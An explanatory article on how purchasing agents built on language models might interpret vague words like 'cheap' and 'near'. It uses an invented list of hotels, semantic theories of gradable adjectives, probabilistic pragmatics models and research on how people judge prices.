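# Cheap, nearby and soon: vague and gradable words in requests to purchasing agents

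## What a request for "a cheap hotel near the center" leaves open

Purchasing agents are computer programs, usually built on large language models, that look for goods and services, compare the offers and pay for one on a person's behalf. People instruct them in ordinary language, for example to book a cheap hotel near the center or order a desk lamp that arrives soon. "Cheap", "near" and "soon" are vague, but hotel sites and shops list prices in euros, distances in kilometers and deliveries by date. Before paying, the agent has to turn "cheap" into an amount of money, or act as if it had.

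Philosophers and linguists studied words like "cheap" and "near" long before software bought anything, and most of the useful vocabulary for describing them is theirs. This section explains that vocabulary using a fictional example, with invented figures, of a city where ten hotels have a room free on the requested night.

| Hotel | Price per night (euros) | Distance to center (km) |
|---|---|---|
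| A | 58 | 4.5 |
| B | 64 | 3.2 |
| C | 72 | 1.9 |
| D | 79 | 2.4 |
| E | 88 | 1.1 |
| F | 95 | 0.7 |
| G | 110 | 0.9 |
| H | 128 | 0.4 |
| I | 165 | 0.3 |
| J | 240 | 0.2 |

A traveler asks an agent for a cheap hotel near the center, but prices mostly rise toward the center. Hotel A is the cheapest and the farthest out, while Hotel J is the most central and costs more than four times as much.

### Words that come in degrees

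"Cheap" is a gradable adjective, meaning that it applies in degrees, so one hotel can be very cheap, or cheaper than another. Prepositions and adverbs can be gradable too. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, counts "near the ocean" as a gradable expression, since one house can be nearer the ocean than another. The adverb "soon" is also gradable, with the comparative "sooner". Grammarians call "cheap" the positive form, "cheaper" the comparative and "cheapest" the superlative.

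The positive form needs something that the comparative and superlative do without. On a standard analysis, which MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, takes over from Kennedy, a gradable adjective matches each thing to a point on a scale. For "cheap" the scale is price. Hotel A is cheaper than hotel B if price(A) < price(B), and since 58 is less than 64, it is. "Cheapest" involves the same comparison, made against every hotel in the set. But a hotel x is cheap, in the positive form, only if

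price(x) ≤ θ

where θ is the threshold, the highest price that still counts as cheap. (Linguists also call it the standard.) The hotel site supplies every price. It does not supply θ, and neither does the traveler.

This is why "book the cheapest hotel" is an easy instruction. The agent books A without deciding what counts as cheap. "A hotel under 100 euros" is also easy, because the traveler has named the cut-off. It still leaves six hotels, A to F, but there is no doubt about which six, so philosophers would call the phrase general rather than vague.

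A superlative removes the threshold only for its own adjective, so "the cheapest hotel near the center" still depends on what "near" means. If it means within 0.5 km, the answer is hotel H at 128 euros. Within 1 km it is F at 95 euros, within 1.2 km it is E at 88, and within 2 km it is C at 72. An agent also cannot safely read "cheap" as "cheapest", because a traveler who wanted the lowest price in the city at any distance would probably have asked for it.

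What counts as cheap also depends on the comparison class, the set of things the speaker judges the item against. Ninety-five euros may be cheap for a hotel room but expensive for a hostel bed. McNabb's experiment in *Standard Fixing and Context Manipulation* shows how strongly the surrounding items matter. Thirty English speakers saw pictures of four similar objects, such as ladders, and described the circled one. The circled object stayed the same while the other three changed. Across eight adjectives (including "tall", "big" and "short", but not "cheap"), 82% of answers used the adjective, with or without "very", when the circled object had the most of the property among the four, compared with about 27% when it had the least.

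Even after the comparison class is named, the threshold can vary. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table. A listener asked for "the large one" hands over the largest, but the same listener asked for "the four large ones" hands over the four largest. The speaker moves the threshold by rewording the request. Similarly, a traveler who asked about "the two cheap ones" on the hotel list would mean A and B. "A cheap hotel" gives no count, so the agent can't use one to work out the threshold.

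Whatever the threshold, some hotels will be close to it. These are borderline cases, to which the word "cheap" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. On this list, A is cheap and J is not, but reasonable people could disagree about F. The agent already knows F's exact price, and more facts would not settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the similar example of a man who is 1.8 meters tall, where no measurement will show that he is clearly tall or clearly not tall.

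Borderline cases also give rise to the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. A room at 58 euros is cheap, and if a room at some price is cheap, then surely a room costing one euro more is cheap too. Repeating that step 182 times leads to the false conclusion that J, at 240 euros, is cheap. It is hard to say which step is wrong, so any exact threshold will look a little arbitrary, even a sensible one.

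### Vague, ambiguous or incomplete

A word is vague when it has one meaning with no sharp boundary, and ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Center" can be ambiguous in a city with both an old town and a business district, and "cheap" has a second sense, "shoddy", that few travelers intend. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, prefers to treat vagueness as a special form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie very close together. For example, "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are both ways of making "tall" precise, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. On either view, an agent can offer the traveler a choice between the old town and the business district, but it can't sensibly offer a choice among all the prices between 58 and 240 euros.

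Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can make a vague word precise at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, while MacFarlane thinks speakers can legitimately draw such lines when they have a reason to. This disagreement matters little for purchases, because a traveler who adds "by cheap I mean under 90" has given the agent the price limit it needs, whether or not the meaning of "cheap" has changed.

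Leaving out the date does not make a request vague or ambiguous, but the agent cannot book without one. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack information needed to complete them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) adds that an ambiguity is usually visible in the request itself but missing information is not, so a model can fill in a presumed value without mentioning it. Models can make the same kind of unstated assumption about vague words. They may do so more often, because a hotel site will not sell a room without a date, but nothing on the site stops an agent from making up its own meaning for "cheap".

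Researchers use the term "underspecification" differently. *LHAW* reserves it for missing information. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use it more broadly. Their categories include missing components ("what's the capital?" with no country), words with more than one possible referent ("the Giants", which could be a football or baseball team) and undetermined standards, as in a request for the best smartwatches of 2023. "A cheap hotel" falls into the last of these categories.

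Most measurements of agents concern the other kinds of gap. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three areas. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, agents' task completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that fall is unsurprising, since the scoring included rules that the agents had never seen, and the rules concerned matters like access permissions, not prices. Still, "cheap" works as a constraint on a booking, and the result suggests that an agent that misjudges it will complete the booking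 at the wrong price, with no error message.

### A request is not a description

Suppose a friend comes back from a trip and says she stayed in a cheap hotel near the center. She has seen the hotel and paid the bill. Her listener gets a rough idea of the price and does not need to know exactly where "cheap" ends, for example whether she would also call a room at 110 euros cheap.

Asking for a cheap hotel differs from describing a hotel as cheap in what philosophers call direction of fit. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, explains the term with a story he credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks around a supermarket with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But if the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list. The shopper cannot fix the mistake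 by crossing out "bacon", because his purchases were supposed to match the list. The difference is greater if the lists say "cheap bacon", because the detective writes "cheap" after seeing the price, while the shopper has to decide in the aisle which prices count as cheap. An agent that books hotel G is in the shopper's position, so it cannot fix a bad choice by describing 110 euros as cheap.

The traveler also has not seen the list. In 1902 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined a statement as vague when the speaker's habits of language do not determine whether she would have counted certain possible cases in or out, had she thought of them. A traveler who has never heard of hotel F may have no view on whether 95 euros is cheap. If so, she has no cutoff for the agent to discover, however well it knows her. MacFarlane thinks this is normal for people who use vague words, and compares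 it to planning to buy toothpaste without having settled on a brand.

Speakers often have good reason not to set an exact cut-off for a vague word. In another of MacFarlane's examples, a college admissions office would be foolish to fix a cut-off score before reading the files, since the right score depends on who has applied. An agent can likewise look at all ten hotels before it settles what "cheap" will mean, but it must eventually decide. MacFarlane also describes a worker in an apple-sorting plant who must put every apple either in the crate for large ones or in the crate for the rest. A purchase is more like the sorting plant than like the conversation with the friend, because the agent settles the matter when it pays for a room.

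Ranking the hotels instead of setting thresholds suits an agent that shows the traveler a list, but an agent that books must still commit to one hotel. Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* illustrates the case for ranking with an emperor who is looking for a stolen diamond among 1,000 eunuchs and knows only that a dying witness called the thief tall. If the emperor takes "tall" to mean "above average height" and the witness used it more loosely, his men may search 500 people in vain and then, on average, another 250. With no description at all, they would have expected to search 500. Searching from the tallest downward avoids this problem, provided that taller people are more likely to be called tall. The emperor will recognize the thief by the diamond in his pocket, but an agent that books the first hotel on its ranking gets no such confirmation. To rank hotels on both price and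 distance, it must also first decide how many euros a kilometer is worth.

### What the threshold decides

Suppose "near" means within 1 km, which leaves F, G, H, I and J. The agent also needs a threshold for "cheap", and "below average" seems a fair reading. The mean price of the ten hotels is 109.90 euros. Six hotels cost less, and only F is also near, so the agent books F. But the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth prices, is an equally ordinary kind of average, and it is 91.50 euros. Only A to E cost less than that, and none of them is within 1 km, so no hotel fits the request.

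| "Cheap" means below | "Near" means within | Hotels left |
|---|---|---|
| 109.90, the mean of all ten | 1 km | F |
| 91.50, the median of all ten | 1 km | none |
| 91.50, the median of all ten | 1.2 km | E |
| 147.60, the mean of the five within 1 km | 1 km | F, G, H |
| 128, the median of the five within 1 km | 1 km | F, G |

If "cheap" means below the mean price, a change in one hotel's price can affect whether another counts as cheap. Hotel G costs ten cents more than the mean, so it doesn't qualify. If J raised its price from 240 to 242 euros, the mean would rise to 110.10 euros and G would count as cheap, even though G hadn't changed and no one looking for a cheap room was considering J. If the median rule leaves no hotels, an agent that loosens it has to decide whether to relax "cheap" or "near". Raising the price limit to just over 95 euros adds F. Raising the distance limit to 1.1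 km instead adds E, which is 7 euros cheaper than F and 400 meters farther from the center.

So the agent has to choose a comparison class, since "a cheap hotel near the center" could mean cheap among all ten hotels or cheap among the central ones. It also has to choose a threshold within that class, which people set differently. Égré notes that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old disagree about who is old, and two travelers may disagree about whether 95 euros is cheap. Finally, the agent has to decide whether to make these choices itself or ask the traveler. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts their responses to incomplete queries into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed that the query is incomplete. In the last case, the traveler receives a confirmation for hotel F without learning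 that the choice depended on a mean of 109.90 euros.

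## How context sets the threshold for a word like "cheap"

Hotel F counts as cheap if the threshold is the mean price on the list, but not if it is the median. Linguists usually say, correctly, that context decides such cases, but this doesn't tell an agent how to calculate the threshold. More detailed accounts disagree about what in the context sets it. Christopher Kennedy points to what stands out in the comparison class, and Delia Graff to the interests of the people involved. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman start from how a listener reasons about why the speaker used the word at all.

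### Standing out from the comparison class

Kennedy's 2007 paper *Vagueness and Grammar* offers a widely used semantics for the positive form. Kennedy writes g(x) for the point that x occupies on the adjective's scale. An unpronounced element, labeled *pos*, compares that point with a standard:

x is A if and only if g(x) ≥ s(g)

The function s returns a standard for the context, chosen so that things that meet it stand out for the relevant property. The scale for "cheap" runs toward lower prices, so a hotel x counts as cheap when price(x) ≤ θ, where θ is the standard that s returns.

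Requiring that things stand out rules out some thresholds that the inequality alone would allow. A room at 109 euros costs less than the mean of the ten hotels, 109.90, but nobody would remark on its low price. Kennedy's formula does not specify how far below the others a price must be to stand out, and s is only a placeholder for the answer.

Some gradable adjectives need much less help from context. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, contrast relative adjectives such as "long" and "big" with absolute ones such as "straight", "empty" and "open". Emptiness has a maximum, so "empty" can mean "at the maximum", and "open" needs only a degree above zero. Length has no maximum, so the threshold for "long" has to come from context. The modifiers "completely" and "slightly" help tell the two kinds apart. "Completely empty" and "slightly open"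 are fine, but "completely long" is odd, and "slightly long" makes sense only as "slightly too long". "Cheap" behaves like "long", since "completely cheap" is also odd. A traveler who asks for a full refund on cancellation therefore gives the agent an exact threshold, 100% of the price, while one who asks for a cheap room leaves the agent to infer the threshold from context.

Even absolute adjectives like "empty" can be used loosely. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a theater owner complaining to a band's manager can call the theater empty when a few people had turned up. The same owner should not say so to a detective who wants to know whether a murder suspect was in the audience. The attendance and the comparison class are the same in both conversations, but the listener's reason for wanting to know is different.

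### Cheap for a purpose

A speaker's purpose also affects the threshold of a relative adjective. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, imagines a casting agent who needs one actor to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and another to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little. She may turn a man away from the Brynner audition because he isn't bald but count him as bald for the Gorbachev one, even though she means bald for a man both times. Similarly, a traveler comparing the same hotels may consider 95 euros a night cheap for one night before an early flight but not for a thirty-night stay.

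Graff (who later published under the name Fara) also distinguishes what is typical of a kind from the average of the members that happen to exist. If an accident killed all the tall basketball players, the average height of basketball players would drop, but the tallest survivor would not become tall for a basketball player. Changes in hotel availability often shift the average price in the same way. Suppose a trade fair fills every hotel on the list except I and J, at 165 and 240 euros. The mean of the remaining prices is 202.50, and I is well below it. An agent that computes its threshold from tonight's vacancies would wrongly book I as a cheap hotel.

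In some requests, the items at hand do affect how an adjective is used. Graff describes asking someone for a book of a very light grayish blue. If it sits among grayish red books, "hand me the blue one" will do, but among cobalt blue books the speaker might ask for "the gray one". This fits McNabb's finding that people describe the same ladder differently depending on what is around it. But Graff's speaker already has one book in mind, and the adjective only has to distinguish it from the others. A traveler who asks for "a cheap hotel" has no particular hotel in mind, so the hotels available that night should probably affect the threshold for "cheap" less than they would if she had asked for "the cheap one" of two.

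On Graff's analysis, "that car is expensive" means that the car costs a lot, that is, significantly more than is typical. By the same pattern, a cheap room costs significantly less than is typical. This leaves open what counts as typical and how large a difference is significant.

"Typical" can refer to several kinds of norm. A friend who opens a refrigerator holding a hundred bottles of beer can say "that's a lot of beer" even if the party needs more, because refrigerators rarely hold so much. An aunt can tell her nephew that he is so tall, even if he is short for his age, because he has grown more than she expected. A traveler's "cheap" may mean less than hotels there usually cost, less than she expected to pay, or less than would strain her budget. A 200-euro room in a city where rooms usually cost 300 euros could be cheap in only the first sense.

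The word "significantly" makes the threshold depend on someone's interests. Graff imagines a small child who watches her make coffee and points out that a few grains have spilled. Replacing them would be a waste of effort, because the two amounts, though different, are the same for present purposes. Likewise, whether a 7-euro difference between hotels is significant depends on what the traveler is trying to do. Graff says that exactly whose interests count is a delicate question, and mostly sets it aside. An agent cannot always do that, because when an employee asks for a cheap hotel and the employer pays, a price difference that matters to one may not matter to the other.

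Graff describes constraints that any acceptable threshold must meet, though she does not think that context and interests settle a single one. These constraints convert easily into checks on an agent's choice. Some cases are clear whatever the standard, so a threshold that makes J cheap is wrong. If F is cheap, then E, which costs less, must be cheap too. No hotel may be both cheap and expensive, and the standard must allow for hotels that are neither. Finally, things that are saliently similar must fall on the same side of the threshold. If two men in an airport are just noticeably different in height, a speaker may have some choice about whether to call them tall, but she cannot call one tall and the other not. So an agent that displays two rooms at 90 and 91 euros next to each other should not mark only one as cheap.

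Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticized Graff's account and related ones. His best-known counterexample is Mount Everest, which would seem to be tall even if nobody had ever existed to take an interest in its height. This may be a serious problem for a theory of what "tall" means, but it matters little for purchases, where there is always a buyer with interests.

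### Inferring the threshold from the choice of words

Neither account explains how to calculate the threshold. Lassiter and Goodman proposed a method in papers from 2013 and 2017. Theirs is a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener works out a meaning by reasoning about why the speaker chose those words. The listener in their model starts with no assumption about the threshold and infers it together with the price.

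The model has three levels. At the bottom, a literal listener L0 hears an utterance u, takes the threshold θ as given, and discards every price x at which u would be false:

P_L0(x | u, θ) = P(x | u is true at θ)

A speaker S1 knows the price and picks an utterance by weighing how much it would tell the literal listener against the effort of producing it:

P_S1(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(α · [log P_L0(x | u, θ) − C(u)])

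C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and α controls how reliably the speaker picks the better option. The pragmatic listener L1 then reasons backward from the utterance to the price and the threshold at once:

P_L1(x, θ | u) ∝ P_S1(u | x, θ) · P(x) · P(θ)

P(x) is the price prior, which is what the listener expects things of this kind to cost before hearing anything about the item. P(θ) is flat, so every threshold starts out equally likely. The textbook chapter *Fixing free parameters* applies the same approach to "expensive", which it treats as "costing more than some threshold set by the context".

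To see how the equations work, suppose a room costs 60, 90, 120 or 200 euros, with prior probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. "Cheap" means at most 60, 90 or 120 euros, with each threshold equally likely at the start. The speaker either calls the room cheap, with an utterance cost of 0.5, or says nothing, with an utterance cost of 0, and α is 4.

Suppose the threshold is 90 euros and a room costs 90. A literal listener who hears "cheap" rules out every price except 60 and 90 euros. The probability of 60 rises from 0.2 to 1/3, and the probability of 90 rises from 0.4 to 2/3. Silence leaves the probability of 90 at 0.4. The speaker's weight for "cheap" is therefore (2/3)⁴ × e⁻², or 0.0267, and her weight for silence is 0.4⁴, or 0.0256. She says "cheap" with probability 0.0267 / (0.0267 + 0.0256), about 0.51. This probability is the same for a room at 60 euros, because "cheap" multiplies the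 probability of both prices by the same factor.

| Threshold | Share of rooms that qualify | Chance that the speaker calls a qualifying room cheap | Product | Probability after hearing "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.306 | 0.47 |
| 120 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.154 | 0.23 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.658. The middle threshold has the highest value because raising the threshold makes "cheap" true of more rooms but less informative. If "cheap" meant at most 60 euros, it would be so informative that a speaker would almost always use it when it was true, but it would be true of only a fifth of rooms. If it meant at most 120, it would be true of nine rooms in ten, but so uninformative that a speaker would seldom use it. With a threshold of 90, the word is both fairly often true and fairly often worth using.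 The documentation of Linglib, a software library that includes this model, calls the effect a "pragmatic sweet spot".

The listener also learns about the price. The probabilities of 60, 90, 120 and 200 euros become 0.51, 0.41, 0.08 and 0, and the expected price falls from 104 euros to about 77. Lassiter and Goodman can thus explain how "it was a cheap room" conveys information about the price even though neither party has a cut-off in mind.

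But this result depends on the penalty the model gives for saying "cheap". With no penalty, the probabilities of the three thresholds, from strictest to loosest, are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.43, so the loosest is narrowly the most likely. With a penalty of 1, they are 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, so the strictest is easily the most likely. Researchers can't look the penalty up, so they choose a value that fits people's answers. An agent's designer who wanted a threshold from this model would first need such answers about prices.

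### Thresholds as conventions

Qing and Franke's (2014) model resembles Lassiter and Goodman's but explains something different. In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the listener works out a threshold when she hears the word. Qing and Franke ask which thresholds would serve a community best over many conversations, and assume that its members have already learned them. A listener who hears "cheap" then only has to infer the price.

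Xiang and colleagues restate the equations. A threshold's expected success is the probability that a listener will identify the exact price the speaker had in mind. Its utility, U(θ), is that expected success minus a penalty for using the word, with the penalty weighted by how often a speaker would use it. The probability of a threshold is proportional to exp(λ · U(θ)), where λ has the same role as α.

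In the example with four room prices, suppose that silence leaves the listener with her prior. With a threshold of 60, "cheap" identifies the price exactly, which contributes 0.2, and her correct guesses in the silent cases contribute 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26, for an expected success of 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.43 for a threshold of 90 and 0.33 for 120. The strictest threshold is therefore the best convention here even if saying the word takes no effort, whereas Lassiter and Goodman's listener, on the same assumption, slightly favored the loosest. If saying the word did take effort, the strict threshold's lead would widen, because speakers who follow a loose convention use the word more often.

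Both models nonetheless start from people's beliefs about how prices or lengths are distributed. Neither needs Kennedy's distinction between open and closed scales as a separate rule. "Straight" gets a threshold near the maximum because most of the poles people see are straight, and "long" gets a fuzzier one because pole lengths vary widely.

### How well the models match people's judgments

Xiang and colleagues tested both models against three experiments. They made 48 sets of five pictures, half showing everyday objects such as candles and half showing geometric shapes. Only one property varied within a set, such as a candle's height. None of the adjectives concerned price. The relative ones were "big", "small", "long", "tall", "short", "narrow", "wide", "thick" and "thin".

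The first experiment measured prior beliefs. Ninety-seven people chose the "most likely" picture in each set without seeing any adjective, and the researchers treated the share choosing each picture as its prior probability. In the second, 116 people read a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture it appropriately described. In the third, 135 people read, for example, that a speaker had seen a candle and that it was tall, then picked the picture that best matched their guess about its height.

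The second and third tasks measure different things. Ticking pictures shows which candles people are willing to call tall, while guessing the candle's height shows what they learn from someone else's use of the word. The models predict the guesses directly. To predict the ticks, the researchers also assumed that people accept "tall" for a candle to the extent that they think the threshold is at or below its height.

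The table gives R², the share of the variation in people's answers that each model's predictions account for, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Adjectives | Lassiter and Goodman: ticks | Lassiter and Goodman: guesses | Qing and Franke: ticks | Qing and Franke: guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Maximum ("full", "straight") | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Minimum ("open", "bent") | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
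| Relative ("tall", "wide") | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Both models predicted the guesses better than the ticks, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that Bayesian reasoning explains what a speaker communicates better than it explains when a sentence is true. The rows for "full" and "open" show where the models went wrong. People nearly always reserved "full" for the fullest picture, but Lassiter and Goodman's model spread the threshold over lower positions as well. Qing and Franke's model did better on "full" but worse on "open". A convention that ties such words to the ends of their scales, as in Kennedy's account, would fit people's ticks more closely.

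The last row matters most for an agent interpreting "cheap", and it differs from the headline result. On relative adjectives, Lassiter and Goodman's model predicted the ticks better than the guesses (0.82 against 0.69), while Qing and Franke's model predicted both about equally well. If "cheap" resembles "tall", an agent loses little by doing without a convention about endpoints. Xiang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that combined Qing and Franke's thresholds with thresholds worked out from the ticks. On relative adjectives, it scored 0.80 on the guesses, barely above the original's 0.78, and it did worse on adjectives like "open".

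Convention and prior belief also seem to set the threshold together. Foppolo and Panzeri earlier found that people accept a word like "straight" more readily for an everyday object that is not quite straight than for a geometric shape. In the newer data, the thresholds implied by people's ticks were also sharper for shapes than for objects, even with absolute adjectives. A rule that always puts the threshold at the scale's endpoint cannot explain this difference, because the endpoint is the same for a drawn line and a nail.

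The good fits depend on the parameter values and on how the priors are measured. Xiang and colleagues tried 110 combinations of cost and λ, and the R² of Lassiter and Goodman's model for the guesses ranged from 0.26 to 0.81. When they measured the priors a second way, by having people rate every picture on a slider, the priors were nearly flat and the models no longer reproduced the differences between kinds of adjectives. It is unclear which method comes closer to what people believe. Modeling "cheap" would raise the same difficulty, because two reasonable ways of asking travelers what hotels cost might give different price priors and so different thresholds.

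### From describing a room to buying one

These models explain how a listener understands a description of an item that the speaker knows. In the speaker's equation, x is the price of the room she is talking about, but a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap hotel has no such room. The models could be adapted by letting x stand for the price she hopes to pay and replacing silence with a request that does not mention price, such as "a hotel near the center". The equations would stay the same, but their output would be a guess about what she wants. Xiang and colleagues tested people who were judging pictures or guessing what someone had seen, so their results do not show that the adapted version works.

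The ten hotels show what it would deliver. Treat each hotel's price as equally likely, let the threshold fall at any of the ten prices, and keep α at 4 and the cost at 0.5. The most probable threshold is then 88 euros, the price of hotel E, but its probability is only 0.15, and 79 euros is almost as probable. The spread is more useful than the peak. Adding up the probabilities of all thresholds at or above a hotel's price gives the chance that the hotel counts as cheap:

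| Hotel | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (euros) | 58 | 64 | 72 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 110 | 128 | 165 | 240 |
| Chance that it counts as cheap | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

An agent that tried only to satisfy "cheap" would always book A, since A qualifies under every threshold. The inference is useful only when another consideration, here the distance to the center, favors a more expensive room. The agent can then see that moving from E to F saves 400 meters but lowers the chance of satisfying "cheap" from 0.60 to 0.45. To choose between them, it still needs to know how much the traveler cares about 400 meters.

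A weakness of these settings is that the chances in the table depend only on the order of the hotels by price. If J cost 2,400 euros instead of 240, or if G cost 96 instead of 110, every chance would stay the same. Yet for present purposes a room at 96 euros is hard to tell from one at 95, and Graff's similarity constraint would rule out calling one cheap and the other not if both were being considered. A better model would have to account for the sizes of the price gaps, for instance by spreading the possible thresholds evenly across the price range in euros.

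A harder problem is that the traveler may not know the prices the agent sees. The model assumes that speaker and listener share a prior. An agent has the night's listings, while the traveler has memories of other trips, perhaps in another country. The four-price case shows how much this can matter. Only the prior changes from row to row, and the candidate thresholds are still 60, 90 and 120:

| What the traveler expects | 60 | 90 | 120 | 200 | Most likely threshold |
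|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same prices as the agent | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90 (0.47) |
| Lower prices | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 60 (0.51) |
| Higher prices | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 120 (0.55) |

The same word has three different thresholds for the same rooms. The traveler chose the word based on her own expectations, so the agent should use those expectations to work out what she meant. But she might want something different if she knew the real prices. Someone who expects rooms at 60 euros and learns that almost none exist may raise her limit or stay with a friend instead, and the agent cannot determine from the model which she would do.

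Several of its lessons carry over to purchases. A threshold should depend on what similar rooms normally cost, so an agent that doesn't know normal prices should not interpret "cheap". Very strict and very loose readings are both unlikely, in requests as well as descriptions. For example, a traveler who would accept nearly any price had no reason to mention price. The agent's interpretation should also be a spread of possible thresholds. The model's particular numbers do not carry over until someone has fitted it to requests about prices. How people apply "cheap", "near" and "soon", and what numbers language models attach to them, are separate empirical questions.

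### Why no exact threshold can be proved right

Even if an agent had the right comparison class, the traveler's own price prior and a good account of her purposes, it could not show that the threshold was 95 euros rather than 96. The reason is the sorites paradox, whose one-euro steps led earlier to the false conclusion that hotel J is cheap.

Most philosophers, including Graff, reject the premise that if a room is cheap, so is any room costing one euro more. Rejecting it seems to commit them to a sharp boundary, a price at which a room is cheap even though a room costing one euro more is not. Philosophers disagree about what kind of boundary this could be.

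Timothy Williamson holds that a vague word like "tall" has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can know where it is. He argues that we know the word's meaning only inexactly, much as we can judge only roughly how many people are in a crowded stadium by looking. On this view, the cutoff for "cheap" might be exactly 95 euros, and the agent could never find out.

Kit Fine's answer is that a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "There is a last cheap price" is true, because every acceptable way draws a line somewhere. "The last cheap price is 95 euros" is not, because some acceptable ways draw the line at a different price. The agent's exact threshold is then one of many acceptable choices.

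Others think that truth comes in degrees, so that each one-euro step is almost completely true and the small losses of truth add up. Lassiter and Goodman give a probabilistic version of this. If the threshold lies between 58 and 240 euros, the chances that it falls at each of the 182 steps must add up to 1, so the average step has about a 0.5% chance of being the one that fails. A person can therefore reasonably accept a single step but would be wrong to accept all 182 together. Graff doubts that degrees of truth explain much until someone says what they are and why people would mistake a high degree of truth for complete truth.

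Her own explanation relies on the similarity constraint. When someone compares a room at 95 euros with one at 96, the comparison makes their similarity salient, and salient similarity keeps both on the same side of the boundary for "cheap". So the boundary never falls between the two prices someone is comparing, and it can move when they compare a different pair. Stanley objects, in part, to the idea that the truth of a claim about one item in the series can depend on when someone evaluates it.

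These accounts conflict about logic, truth and knowledge, but none of them gives an agent a way to show that one exact price is the correct cut-off. Some cut-offs are still better than others. Graff describes a teacher who splits a class by height into two basketball teams. After the split, it is true that the tall children are on the first team, and it would also have been true if the line had fallen one child further along. It would not have been true if the first team had contained only the tallest child. Similarly, with hotels E and F, an agent can point to prices and purposes to defend a threshold on either side of F, but it could not defend one at 200 euros.

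Asking the traveler for a number doesn't always remove the vagueness. Graff points out that desires can be vague even when the words for them are precise. Someone who wants some champagne may have no exact amount in mind, even though French law strictly defines what champagne is. Similarly, a traveler who says "under 90 euros" might be happy with a well-placed room at 91.

An exact threshold can be right when the purpose has an exact cutoff. In Graff's example, Smith needs enough coffee grounds for his purposes. If he wants a drink, one grain more or less can't matter, and the paradox arises. But one grain can matter if he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other pan, and then nobody is tempted by the paradox. Similarly, if the traveler's employer reimburses hotel bills up to 95 euros and she can't pay anything herself, 95 euros is the correct threshold for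 her purposes.

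## How people use "cheap", "near" and "soon"

A model of "cheap" gives a usable number only after someone has measured how people use the word. Psychologists and consumer researchers have done this for prices, geographers for distances, and computational linguists for times. They mostly studied people judging or describing things, not asking someone else to buy them.

### Prices: the range and the rank

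People who judge whether a price is low or high usually have other prices in mind. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that such judgments are a compromise between two habits. People divide the range from the lowest value to the highest into equal parts and give each part a label, such as "low" or "medium". They also try to use each label about equally often, so they make finer distinctions where many values crowd together. Parducci's range-frequency theory combines the two:

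judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (position in the ranking)

An item's position in the range is (price − lowest price) / (highest price − lowest price). Its position in the ranking is the number of cheaper items divided by the number of other items. Both run from 0 for the cheapest item to 1 for the most expensive. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts.

Hotel F costs 95 euros. The ten prices run from 58 to 240 euros, so F's position in the range is 37/182, or 0.20. Five of the other nine hotels are cheaper, so its position in the ranking is 5/9, or 0.56. With w at 0.5, F's score is the average of the two, 0.38. If the two most expensive hotels, I and J, sell out, the range shrinks to 58 to 128 euros, and F's position in it becomes 37/70, or 0.53. Five of the other seven hotels are cheaper, so its position in the ranking becomes 5/7, or 0.71. F's score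 rises to 0.62, although its price is still 95 euros.

| Hotel | Price (euros) | Score among all ten | Score without I and J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 64 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| C | 72 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| D | 79 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| E | 88 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| F | 95 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| G | 110 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| H | 128 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If a traveler calls a hotel cheap when its score is below 0.4, hotels A to F are cheap on the full list but only A to D are cheap on the shorter one. The highest price she calls cheap drops from 95 euros to 79 because two hotels she would never have booked are gone. Conversely, a booking site can make F look cheaper by showing luxury hotels next to it.

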